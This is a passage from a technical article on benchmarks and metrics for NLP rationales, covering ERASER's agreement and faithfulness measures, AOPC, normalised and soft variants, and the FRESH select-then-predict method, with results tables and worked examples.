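| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
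| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" concludes that attention agrees best with human annotators, but most of the margins over a random baseline are small, and on FEVER it does slightly worse than random.

Attention's two largest leads, on the datasets with the longest texts, may be artefacts of the calculation. If every token has the same score, the only possible cut-off selects the whole text, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of tokens that annotators marked. Standard software draws a straight line from that point to a starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. For Evidence Inference, where the marked share is 0.0134, the area under this line is (1 + 0.0134)/2 = 0.507, almost exactly the reported figure. For BoolQ, the area is 0.53. Attention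 spread almost evenly over thousands of tokens could produce such tied scores.

### How the first hard selectors scored

DeYoung and colleagues tested two kinds of select-then-predict model. The first was their own version of Lei et al.'s jointly trained model, which they trained once on labels alone and once on both labels and human rationales. The second was a pipeline, in which a selector learns from human rationales to recognise evidence, and a separate predictor then learns the task from that evidence. In the stronger pipeline, BERT-to-BERT, both parts are BERT models.

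The task score in the table is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 averaged over the classes for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Lei, labels only: task | Overlap F1 | Lei, with human rationales: task | Overlap F1 | BERT-to-BERT: task | Overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.000 | 0.708 | 0.455 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 | 0.000 | 0.381 | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.052 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.920 | 0.012 | 0.914 | 0.124 | 0.860 | 0.075 |
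| FEVER | 0.718 | 0.000 | 0.719 | 0.218 | 0.877 | 0.835 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 | 0.000 | 0.655 | 0.271 | 0.633 | 0.416 |
| CoS-E | 0.476 | 0.000 | 0.477 | 0.255 | 0.344 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 | 0.261 | 0.917 | 0.693 | 0.733 | 0.704 |

BERT-to-BERT did best on FEVER, with a token F1 of 0.812 against 0.871 for people. It did worst on BoolQ, with 0.134 against 0.617. The length of the evidence probably explains part of the difference. On these datasets the pipeline selects whole sentences, and the average FEVER sentence is 27 tokens long, close to the average marked passage at 31. In BoolQ, sentences average 20 tokens and marked passages 110, so a single sentence inside the right passage would have an intersection over union of about 0.18 and count as a miss.

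Trained on labels alone, the Lei model had an overlap F1 and a token F1 of 0.000 on five datasets, so it found practically none of the words that people had marked. Random selection would have found some, so the selectors had very likely stopped selecting anything. DeYoung and colleagues report that REINFORCE training degenerated in this way on MultiRC and CoS-E. The task scores barely reflect the failure. On FEVER the model still scored 0.718, perhaps because the wording of a claim often hints at whether it is true. On MultiRC it scored slightly higher than BERT-to-BERT, which did find evidence.

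The film reviews show a different failure. The Lei model trained on labels alone had the best task score of the hard selectors, 0.920, but an overlap F1 of only 0.012. Its token F1 was 0.322, so it selected many words that people had marked, but they were scattered and rarely formed a matching span. Even that token F1 is unimpressive because people marked so much of the text. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) reports that random words score 0.312 on the exhaustively annotated reviews when as many are selected as people marked.

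Training the Lei model on human rationales often improved its agreement with annotators but hardly changed its task scores. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that agreement with people does not seem strongly correlated with predictive performance. They suggest that the Lei model beat BERT-to-BERT on several tasks because it could select any words, while BERT-to-BERT had to select whole sentences.

These models received no faithfulness score, because DeYoung and colleagues consider a predictor that sees only the selected text faithful by construction. A footnote adds that the selector and predictor must be independent. DeYoung and colleagues measured faithfulness only for models that give tokens importance scores, by removing the top-scoring tokens or keeping only those. For hard selectors, ERASER therefore measures task performance and how closely the rationales match human ones, without testing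 whether the predictions depend on the rationales.

DeYoung and colleagues also found that no single architecture suited all seven datasets. BERT could process at most 512 tokens at once, so for the longest texts they often had to use older word vectors, which represent a word the same way in every context. The simpler of their two pipelines could select only whole sentences, so it was useless for CoS-E and e-SNLI, where a rationale is a few words. They called for models that could adapt the size of their rationales to the task.

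### Use in 2025 and 2026

Current language models handle long inputs much more easily than earlier ones did. ERASER's agreement metrics are now common in work on other datasets. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for comparing post hoc explanations, includes all three metrics. Muscato, Chen and colleagues write in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) that studies of explainable hate-speech detection commonly follow ERASER.

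ERASER assumes that each text has a single correct rationale, which is a poor fit for hate speech. In HateXplain, a set of English social-media posts, the annotators' agreement on rationales was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's α, another scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A majority vote hides this disagreement. Muscato and colleagues trained one model on majority rationales and another on graded ones, which reflect how many annotators chose each word. Which model agreed better with people depended on the metric. The graded version had a higher AUPRC, 0.798 against 0.753, but a slightly lower overlap F1, 0.530 against 0.539.

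Which method agrees best with human rationales also depends on the data. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that attention agreed best on HateXplain, with a token F1 of 0.60. On posts that mix Hindi and English, LIME did best, with 0.45 when the researchers kept a fixed number of top-scoring words. The results also changed with the rule for turning scores into a hard selection of words.

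Researchers still test new selectors on the film reviews. Brinner and Zarrieß trained one model to classify a text and score its words at the same time, without human rationales. They let every method select as many words as people had marked. Their model reached a token F1 of 0.544, compared with 0.508 for a Lei-style model and 0.626 for a model trained on human rationales. But it matched whole spans better than the model trained on human rationales, scoring 0.195 to 0.169. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute this to the mismatch between the sparse training highlights and the exhaustive test annotations. Their span score averages the best overlap for each span and has no 0.5 threshold, so it isn't comparable with ERASER's similarly named overlap F1.

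Other researchers use the human rationales to score the evidence that language models quote. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 to quote the evidence for their answers on datasets including MultiRC and Evidence Inference. On MultiRC, the F1 between GPT-4's quotes and the human rationales was 0.71 when its answer was right and 0.59 when it was wrong.

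*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiRC's rationales to help explain what a language model loses when software shortens its input. To save space, agents often delete old text and keep what seems relevant to the current question. Yao and colleagues had gpt-6-luna keep the quarter of sentences in MultiRC paragraphs most relevant to the current question, then asked other questions about the same paragraphs. The shortened text held 50% of the evidence for the current question, twice what random deletion would keep. It held only 18% of the evidence for later questions that relied on entirely different sentences, and accuracy on those questions was 2.9 percentage points lower than with random deletion. This test requires separate evidence for several questions about one text, which MultiRC provides.

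*Online Evidence-Containment Prediction over Text Spans under Distinct Queries* (Liu and Ding, 2026) uses Evidence Inference to study how a system can find evidence in a long article with few checks. If a check shows that a paragraph contains no complete piece of evidence, the system can rule out every sentence in it. Liu and Ding found that 27% of the examples have more than one acceptable piece of evidence. Finding any one of them is enough for their task, but under ERASER's token recall, a model that stops after finding one loses credit for the others.

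## How ERASER tests whether a model relied on its rationale

Besides its agreement metrics, ERASER has two metrics of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure how much a model's confidence falls when part of the text is missing. They need no human annotations. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

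comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

The class stays the same throughout, even if the model would predict a different one for the shortened text.

Suppose a model predicts with probability 0.90 that a beer review is positive. The probability falls to 0.35 when the rationale is removed from the review, and to 0.80 when only the rationale is kept. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The high comprehensiveness suggests that the model needed the selected words, and the low sufficiency suggests that they were nearly enough by themselves.

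Both metrics can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale was the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident given only the rationale than given the full input. This is less worrying because, if a positive review also contains complaints, a rationale consisting of the praise should raise the model's confidence.

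The two metrics can disagree about which of two rationales is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with an artificial model that has four input features. One pair of features has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.65, while another has 0.95 and 0.70. The second pair is better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, but the first is better on sufficiency, where lower is better. The metrics can conflict because sufficiency depends on what the model predicts from the selected words alone, while comprehensiveness depends on what it predicts from the remaining words. If a review praises the beer's colour twice, a rationale with one of the two phrases may be sufficient, but deleting it will have little effect.

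Longer rationales also tend to score better. A rationale that contains the whole text has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and close to the highest possible comprehensiveness. Scores are therefore comparable only between rationales of similar length.

### Applying the metrics to importance scores

Importance scores need a cut-off before the formulas can be applied to them. ERASER's simpler option is to take as many of the top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, which is roughly 70 for a typical film review. This takes little compute, because the model only has to process two shortened versions of each text. But the result depends on a single cut-off, which in turn depends on how thoroughly the annotators worked.

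The other option is to repeat the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results. DeYoung and colleagues call this average the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC). They adapted it from image classification, where researchers remove regions of an image in order of importance and track the change in the model's output. In the following example, the model's confidence on the full text is 0.90.

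| Top-scoring tokens | Confidence without them | Fall | Confidence with only them | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

ERASER's formula includes the 0% row, so it divides by six. AOPC comprehensiveness is 1.50/6 = 0.25, and AOPC sufficiency is 1.20/6 = 0.20. Without the 0% row, comprehensiveness would be 1.50/5 = 0.30 and sufficiency would be 0.80/5 = 0.16.

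For comprehensiveness, the 0% row always adds zero, so it only shrinks every score by a sixth. For sufficiency, it adds the fall in confidence when the model is given no text. That fall can be large, but it is the same for every explanation of a given prediction. The row therefore never changes which of two explanations scores better on the same text and model.

Other researchers calculate AOPC differently. Sun leaves out the 0% row and measures falls in the logarithm of the probability. For short texts, Sun uses the top one to five tokens instead of percentages. This avoids a problem with ERASER's 1% cut-off, which is less than a third of a token for an average CoS-E question. AOPC scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

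### Attention, gradients and LIME against random scores

DeYoung and colleagues measured how well three kinds of importance score agreed with people. They also used AOPC to test these scores, along with random scores averaged over ten runs. In each cell of the table, comprehensiveness comes first and sufficiency second. The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
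|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
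| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on both metrics in every dataset except Evidence Inference. Attention did much better than random scores only on the film reviews. On the other six datasets, its comprehensiveness was within 0.024 of the random baseline, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was clearly worse than random.

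Ranking the methods by comprehensiveness nearly reverses their ranking by agreement with people. On the film reviews, attention agreed best with human annotators, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). The contrast was starker on CoS-E. Random scores agreed with people about as well as any method did, and better than LIME, but LIME's comprehensiveness was three times that of random scores. LIME's top-ranked words affected the model's predictions even though people had not marked them.

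LIME may have an unfair advantage because it computes its scores by deleting words, as the test does. Critics of deletion metrics have objected more generally that these metrics are themselves a way of attributing importance, so a good score may only show that the method being tested is similar to the metric.

The random baseline also helps to identify cases where the metrics are uninformative. The models for Evidence Inference and BoolQ performed poorly, and no method's comprehensiveness exceeded 0.046. DeYoung and colleagues conclude that weak models tend to order tokens poorly. The scores may also be low because these models made little use of the text, in which case even a perfect explanation would have low comprehensiveness. With random tokens, both metrics were close to zero, so the models were about as confident with a random fraction of an article as with all of it.

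The film-review model was much more sensitive to which words it received. Its confidence fell by an average of 0.330 when it received only random words, but by only 0.093 when it received only LIME's top words. A gap this large is better evidence that a method has found words the model relied on.

### Human rationales under the same test

A model's confidence on empty input limits what the metrics can show. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example from WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. The comment "makes sense. have a good one" contains no attack, so its rationale is empty. The model also predicts "no attack" on empty input, so the rationale has nearly perfect sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness is 0 because removing an empty rationale leaves the comment unchanged.

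Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the "null difference", which is the fall in confidence from the full text to an empty one. They reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. In terms of ERASER's metrics, their formulas are

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = 1 − sufficiency / null difference

They count negative values of ERASER's metrics as zero and limit the results to between 0 and 1. In the first example above, suppose the model's confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.30 on an empty text. The null difference is then 0.60, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.10/0.60 = 0.83. If another model's confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.75, the same sufficiency of 0.10 becomes 1 − 0.10/0.15 = 0.33. The rationale deserves less credit in this case because the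 model was almost as confident without any text.

Carton and colleagues used these metrics to score human rationales in six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They tested logistic regression, random forests, a recurrent network and RoBERTa, a Transformer similar to BERT. Before normalisation, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for the two simplest models in five of the six datasets. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5.

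Before normalisation, removing evidence that refuted a claim in FEVER lowered the model's confidence more than removing evidence that supported one. The difference largely disappeared after normalisation, so it probably came from the model's bias towards one answer. Similar differences between classes remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC. Normalisation also caused a problem on short film-review excerpts. Logistic regression rarely gave probabilities above 0.7 on them, so its null differences were small and its normalised scores were very high.

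A human rationale can score low because of a flaw in the annotation or in the model. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotator marked the evidence but left out the album's title, so the rationale alone was almost useless to the model. In one abusive comment, the annotator marked one insult but missed another, so deleting the marked words had almost no effect. In an e-SNLI example, a man sits on a couch in one sentence and lies on it in the other. Carton and colleagues attribute the low sufficiency there to the model not having learned that sitting and lying conflict.

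A fall in confidence often did not mean a fall in accuracy. In MultiRC, giving RoBERTa only the human rationales lowered its confidence but raised its accuracy. In e-SNLI, however, accuracy fell significantly with the same input. Training and testing RoBERTa on rationales gave better results than training it on full texts in four of the six datasets, with a significant gain in e-SNLI. That gain may be partly artificial, because the position of the highlights in e-SNLI can reveal the label.

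Neither metric shows whether a rationale contains unnecessary words. Carton and colleagues therefore deleted random words from each rationale, increasing the share in steps of 5%, and recalculated both metrics. If sufficiency falls slowly, some of the words are unnecessary. They may be irrelevant, or they may be redundant, meaning that each would be useful without the others. Comprehensiveness distinguishes these cases because words deleted from the rationale return to the rest of the text. Redundant evidence lets the model recover its prediction from that text, so comprehensiveness falls quickly, whereas irrelevant words change it little. The test showed that human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks were highly redundant. The words depended more on each other in MultiRC, where answering a question requires several sentences.

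### Normalised AOPC

The null difference does not capture everything about a model that affects its scores. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two models that add up four features, each equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

In a model this simple, each weight is exactly the importance of its feature, so both models have a perfect explanation. Edin and colleagues calculate AOPC by deleting one feature at a time and averaging the reduction in output over the steps. For f₁, deleting features from most to least important reduces the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75. For f₂, the reductions are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which gives 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because f₂ relies mostly on one feature. Carton's normalisation would not help, because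 both models fall from 1 to 0 when all the features are deleted.

Comprehensiveness also depends on how a model combines features. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one has no effect, but if the model needs both, deleting one removes the whole effect. In two further toy models, the best possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 when either feature in a pair was enough and 0.925 when the model needed both.

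The remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the tokens could achieve for the same model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Perfect explanations of f₁ and f₂ then both have a comprehensiveness of 1. The limits are hard to find because a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million orderings, and longer texts have far too many to check. Edin and colleagues instead use beam search, which builds orderings one token at a time and keeps only the B best partial orderings at each step. This takes about B·N² runs of the model for N tokens, compared with N for ordinary AOPC. With B = 5, the search for BERT on one A100 processor took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and about ten minutes for one of 512. For models trained on one dataset of news articles, the limits did not stabilise until B = 1,000.

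On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared AOPC across models, and warn that those studies' conclusions may be wrong.

Normalisation often changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the order of explanation methods for a single model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between ordinary and normalised sufficiency was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods, where 1 means an identical order. This objection therefore mostly does not affect ERASER's comparison of LIME, attention and gradients within one dataset. However, LIME's higher comprehensiveness on e-SNLI than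 on the film reviews does not show that it explains the e-SNLI model better.

### Soft erasure

AOPC uses the order of the tokens but ignores the size of their scores. Two methods that rank the words of a review identically get the same result, even if one gives nearly all the importance to "pleasant" and the other spreads it evenly. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, address this by erasing part of each token's vector. For a token with an importance of 0.8, their "soft sufficiency" test keeps each number in the vector with probability 0.8 and sets the rest to zero. Their "soft comprehensiveness" test keeps each number with probability 0.2. They then apply Carton's normalisation. The method needs no cut-off, and because it seldom removes a whole token, Zhao and Aletras expect the altered inputs to be closer to the model's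 training data than texts with words missing.

The hard and soft metrics can be compared by their diagnosticity, which is the share of cases in which a metric rates a method's importance scores as more faithful than random scores for the same text. Across five methods and four datasets, soft comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.529, compared with 0.394 for the hard version. Soft sufficiency had 0.462, compared with 0.349 for the hard version.

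These are improvements, but only soft comprehensiveness did better than the 0.5 expected by chance, and only slightly. Either the metrics often fail to score a better explanation higher, or the five methods often fail to provide one. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because nobody knows which words the models relied on.

Another flaw of the soft metrics, which ERASER's cut-offs avoid, is that methods with higher average scores keep more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026) measured this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews and a version of the metrics that keeps or removes whole token vectors. Random scores kept an average of 80 words, while DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, kept 20. Higher soft sufficiency is supposed to be better, but random scores had 0.132 and DeepLIFT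 only 0.087.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power chosen so that the average matches a target. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.34 without changing their order. They repeat the test with targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. With this correction, all the methods had better average sufficiency than random scores on both Llama and Mistral, another language model. But on each model, at least two established methods did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. A method that Huang and Chan designed themselves had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. They report that methods generally beat random scores only when the target was above 0.5, which is a weak result for explanations meant to identify a few important words.

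### Which versions are in use

None of the newer metrics has replaced the original pair. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses AOPC comprehensiveness and sufficiency to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of explanations. Removing layers changes the model, so Edin and colleagues' recommendation to use normalised scores applies here. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) reports normalised AOPC alongside ERASER's two metrics.

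*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) and *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) also still use Carton's normalisation. For language models, *Noiser* (2025) adds soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness into a single faithfulness score, which hides any conflict between them. EvalxNLP's documentation page *Evaluation Metrics* also includes soft sufficiency but marks lower values as better, whereas Zhao and Aletras define it so that higher is better.

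## FRESH: turning importance scores into a hard selection

Deletion tests estimate how much a trained model relied on certain words. Jain and colleagues avoid this estimate by training a new model on those words alone. They call their method FRESH, short for Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding ("saliency" means importance). Like Lei et al.'s model, FRESH learns from labels for whole texts and needs no human highlights. But it trains its parts one at a time, so it needs neither REINFORCE nor an alternative such as HardKuma.

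### Three parts trained in turn

1. A support model learns the task from full texts in the usual way. FRESH uses it only to get an importance score for each token and discards its predictions.
2. A selector turns the scores into a hard selection. It can be a simple rule, such as keeping the three highest-scoring tokens, or a separate model that learns to tag each token as in or out, using the rule's selections as training labels.
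3. A predictor learns the task from the selected text alone. At test time it again receives only selected text.

The hard selection happens between two ordinary training runs, so no gradient has to pass through it. This avoids the problem that makes joint training difficult.

FRESH can use importance scores from any method that scores tokens. Jain and colleagues tested gradients and the attention weights of BERT and two of its variants. These models often split a rare word into several pieces. The word's attention score is then the sum of its pieces' scores.

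"Faithful by construction" means that the predictor never receives the words outside the rationale, so they cannot directly affect its output. The predictor also computes its own vectors from the rationale instead of reusing the support model's, which would contain information from the rest of the text.

The rationale is faithful even if the importance scores aren't. Suppose the support model gives a high attention weight to a word that had no effect on its prediction. The selector may then pass on a useless word, and the predictor may make more mistakes, but the rationale still shows exactly what text the predictor received. This would be true even if the words were selected at random.

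Because the guarantee applies only to the new predictor, FRESH can't explain the decisions of a classifier already in use. For tasks such as MultiRC, the predictor also receives the whole question, so the rationale covers only the part of the predictor's input that comes from the passage.

The test with planted articles showed that a predictor can also ignore some of the words it receives. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why the selector chose a particular rationale or how the predictor used it.

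### Top-k and contiguous rationales

Suppose the support model gives these scores to a sentence from a film review:

| The | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | truly | superb | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

With a rationale length of k = 3, the top-k rule selects the three highest-scoring tokens, "thin", "truly" and "superb", regardless of their position. Their scores add up to 0.61.

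The contiguous rule selects the three consecutive tokens with the highest total score. If a_t is the score of token t, the span starts at the position s that maximises a_s + a_{s+1} + a_{s+2}. The best span is "is truly superb", with 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.41. The next best are "truly superb" with the full stop, at 0.39, and "is thin but", at 0.36.

Top-k always captures at least as much of the total score as the contiguous method, because it can choose any three tokens. Here it keeps both the complaint and the praise, but a reader can't tell from "thin truly superb" that the plot is thin and the acting is superb. The contiguous rationale is easier to read, but it omits the complaint and uses one of its three tokens on "is".

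Jain and colleagues set k as a share of each text. Where human rationales existed, they used the average share that people had marked, rounded to the nearest 10%. Otherwise they used 20%.

### One budget for a whole dataset

Both rules also have a global version, in which all the texts in a dataset share one budget of tokens. If the chosen share is p and text i has n_i tokens, the per-text version selects p·n_i tokens from text i. The global version selects p·Σn_i tokens in total, so a text with many high-scoring tokens can have a longer rationale than another text of the same length.

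For top-k, this means ranking all the tokens in the dataset together. Each text first keeps a small share of its own highest-scoring tokens, so that none loses all its words. The remaining places go to the highest-scoring tokens left anywhere in the dataset.

Suppose the dataset contains only the sentence above and "A dull film", with scores of 0.05 for "A", 0.70 for "dull", 0.20 for "film" and 0.05 for the full stop. The budget is four tokens, and each text is guaranteed at least one. A per-text rule might select three tokens from the first sentence and one from the second. The global rule selects "dull" (0.70), "superb" (0.24), "thin" (0.22) and "film" (0.20), so "film" replaces "truly" (0.15).

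One weakness of this rule is that it favors tokens from short texts. Attention weights add up to about one in every text, so these tokens have higher scores on average. In the example, "film" outranks "truly" partly because its text has fewer words. Another drawback is that a text's rationale depends on which other texts are in the dataset.

Contiguous rationales need a different procedure, because adding the next-best token could break the span. Jain and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which always takes the step with the largest immediate gain:

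1. For each text, find the best span of every permitted length.
2. Start with the shortest permitted span in each text.
3. For each text, calculate how much the total score would rise if its current span were replaced by the best span that is one token longer. The longer span doesn't have to contain the current one.
4. Make the replacement with the largest gain anywhere in the dataset, and repeat until the budget is used up.

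With a minimum length of one, the two sentences start with "superb" (0.24) and "dull" (0.70). Extending the first to "truly superb" would add 0.15, and extending the second to "dull film" would add 0.20, so the second grows first. In the next round, extending the first would still add 0.15, but extending the second again would add only 0.05, so the first grows. The selection is now "truly superb" and "dull film", which uses up the budget of four.

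The greedy algorithm can miss the best solution because it evaluates only one token ahead. With a budget of six tokens, it would next compare extending a span to "is truly superb", which adds 0.02, with extending the span in the second sentence, which adds 0.05. It would extend the span in the second sentence twice, for a total score of 1.39. But "acting is truly superb" and "dull film" also use six tokens and total 1.44. The algorithm never reaches "acting" because it would first have to add the low-scoring "is".

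Jain and colleagues write that the global and per-text rules performed about the same and that a statistical test found no significant difference. The results in their appendix support this for top-k but not for contiguous rationales. The table shows how the predictor's F1 changed when the global contiguous rule replaced the per-text one. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two rules were equally good.

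| Dataset | Gradient scores | Attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| SST | −0.0097 (p = 0.138) | −0.0133 (p = 0.035) |
| AG News | −0.0433 (p < 0.001) | −0.0257 (p < 0.001) |
| Evidence Inference | −0.0126 (p = 0.614) | −0.0145 (p = 0.217) |
| Movie Reviews | −0.0221 (p = 0.003) | −0.0232 (p = 0.035) |
| MultiRC | −0.0041 (p = 0.219) | −0.0038 (p = 0.307) |

For contiguous rationales, the global rule did worse in all ten comparisons. Five of those differences are significant at the usual 5% level, and three remain significant at 0.5%, a stricter threshold that allows for ten tests. For top-k, one of the ten entries is a placeholder. The global rule did better in five of the other nine comparisons, but none of the nine differences is significant. The global rule may have done worse only for contiguous rationales because the greedy algorithm doesn't look ahead, but the experiments don't test this.

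### Comparison with full text and joint training

The main experiments used the per-text rules on five datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative and averaging 17 words. AG News contains short news items on four topics. The other three are also in ERASER, but for Evidence Inference, Jain and colleagues used only the articles' abstracts, which average 349 words.

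The table gives F1 averaged over the classes, with the rationale length for each dataset in the column heading.

| Method | SST (20%) | AG News (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movie Reviews (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Lei et al., contiguous | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Lei et al., top-k | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
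| HardKuma, contiguous | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.45 | – | 0.41 |
| HardKuma, top-k | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 |
| FRESH, gradient, contiguous | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| FRESH, gradient, top-k | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| FRESH, attention, contiguous | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| FRESH, attention, top-k | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The best version of FRESH came within 0.01 of the full-text model on the film reviews and MultiRC, but it was 0.05 behind on Evidence Inference and 0.09 behind on SST. The predictor gets only three or four words of an average SST sentence, whereas it gets 30% of an average film review, which is more than 200 words.

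FRESH's best version beat Lei et al.'s on every dataset except AG News, where it was 0.01 behind. But its accuracy depends on which importance scores it uses. With gradient scores it did worse than Lei et al.'s model on SST, and with attention scores it did slightly worse than their top-k version on MultiRC.

Jain and colleagues conclude that top-k seems to do a little better than the contiguous rule, but their results for FRESH don't support this. Contiguous rationales did better in five of the ten comparisons, top-k did better in three, and two were tied. Top-k's advantage is clearer for Lei et al.'s model, where it did better on four of the five datasets.

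FRESH's scores also usually varied less between runs. Over five runs on SST, its top-k version with attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while Lei et al.'s method scored between 0.47 and 0.84. Evidence Inference was an exception, where FRESH with attention and contiguous rationales ranged from 0.59 to 0.73. HardKuma's scores on AG News ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 with contiguous rationales. The 0.77 in the table can't be the mean of five runs if one of them scored 0.18, so it may be a median.

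The comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint models. During training, both tended to select either the whole text or nothing. To compare all the methods at the same length, Jain and colleagues cut each joint model's rationale to k tokens at test time. A predictor trained with a selector that kept everything would then receive only a tenth or a fifth of the text, whereas FRESH's predictor was trained and tested on rationales of the same length.

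The joint models also received different amounts of tuning. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the length and continuity penalties for Lei et al.'s model and kept the best. They had to repeat this search whenever they changed the rationale length, and many combinations never reached the desired length. They ran HardKuma with its published starting settings. To save computation, they trained only the top two layers of BERT, which they note may particularly hurt methods that set the vectors of unselected tokens to zero, as HardKuma does.

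Training a separate tagging model on the rule's selections did not improve FRESH's results over using the rule directly. The tagging model can also learn from human highlights, but adding these improved FRESH only slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. Lei et al.'s model gained much more from human highlights on Evidence Inference, though its results still varied widely between runs.

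### How well people could use the rationales

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people, like the predictor, could choose the right label from a rationale without seeing the rest of the text. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk one rationale from each of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC examples. For MultiRC, the workers also saw the question and proposed answer. Three people judged each rationale, choosing a label and rating their confidence from 1 to 4 and the text's readability from 1 to 5. Accuracy in the table is for the majority label.

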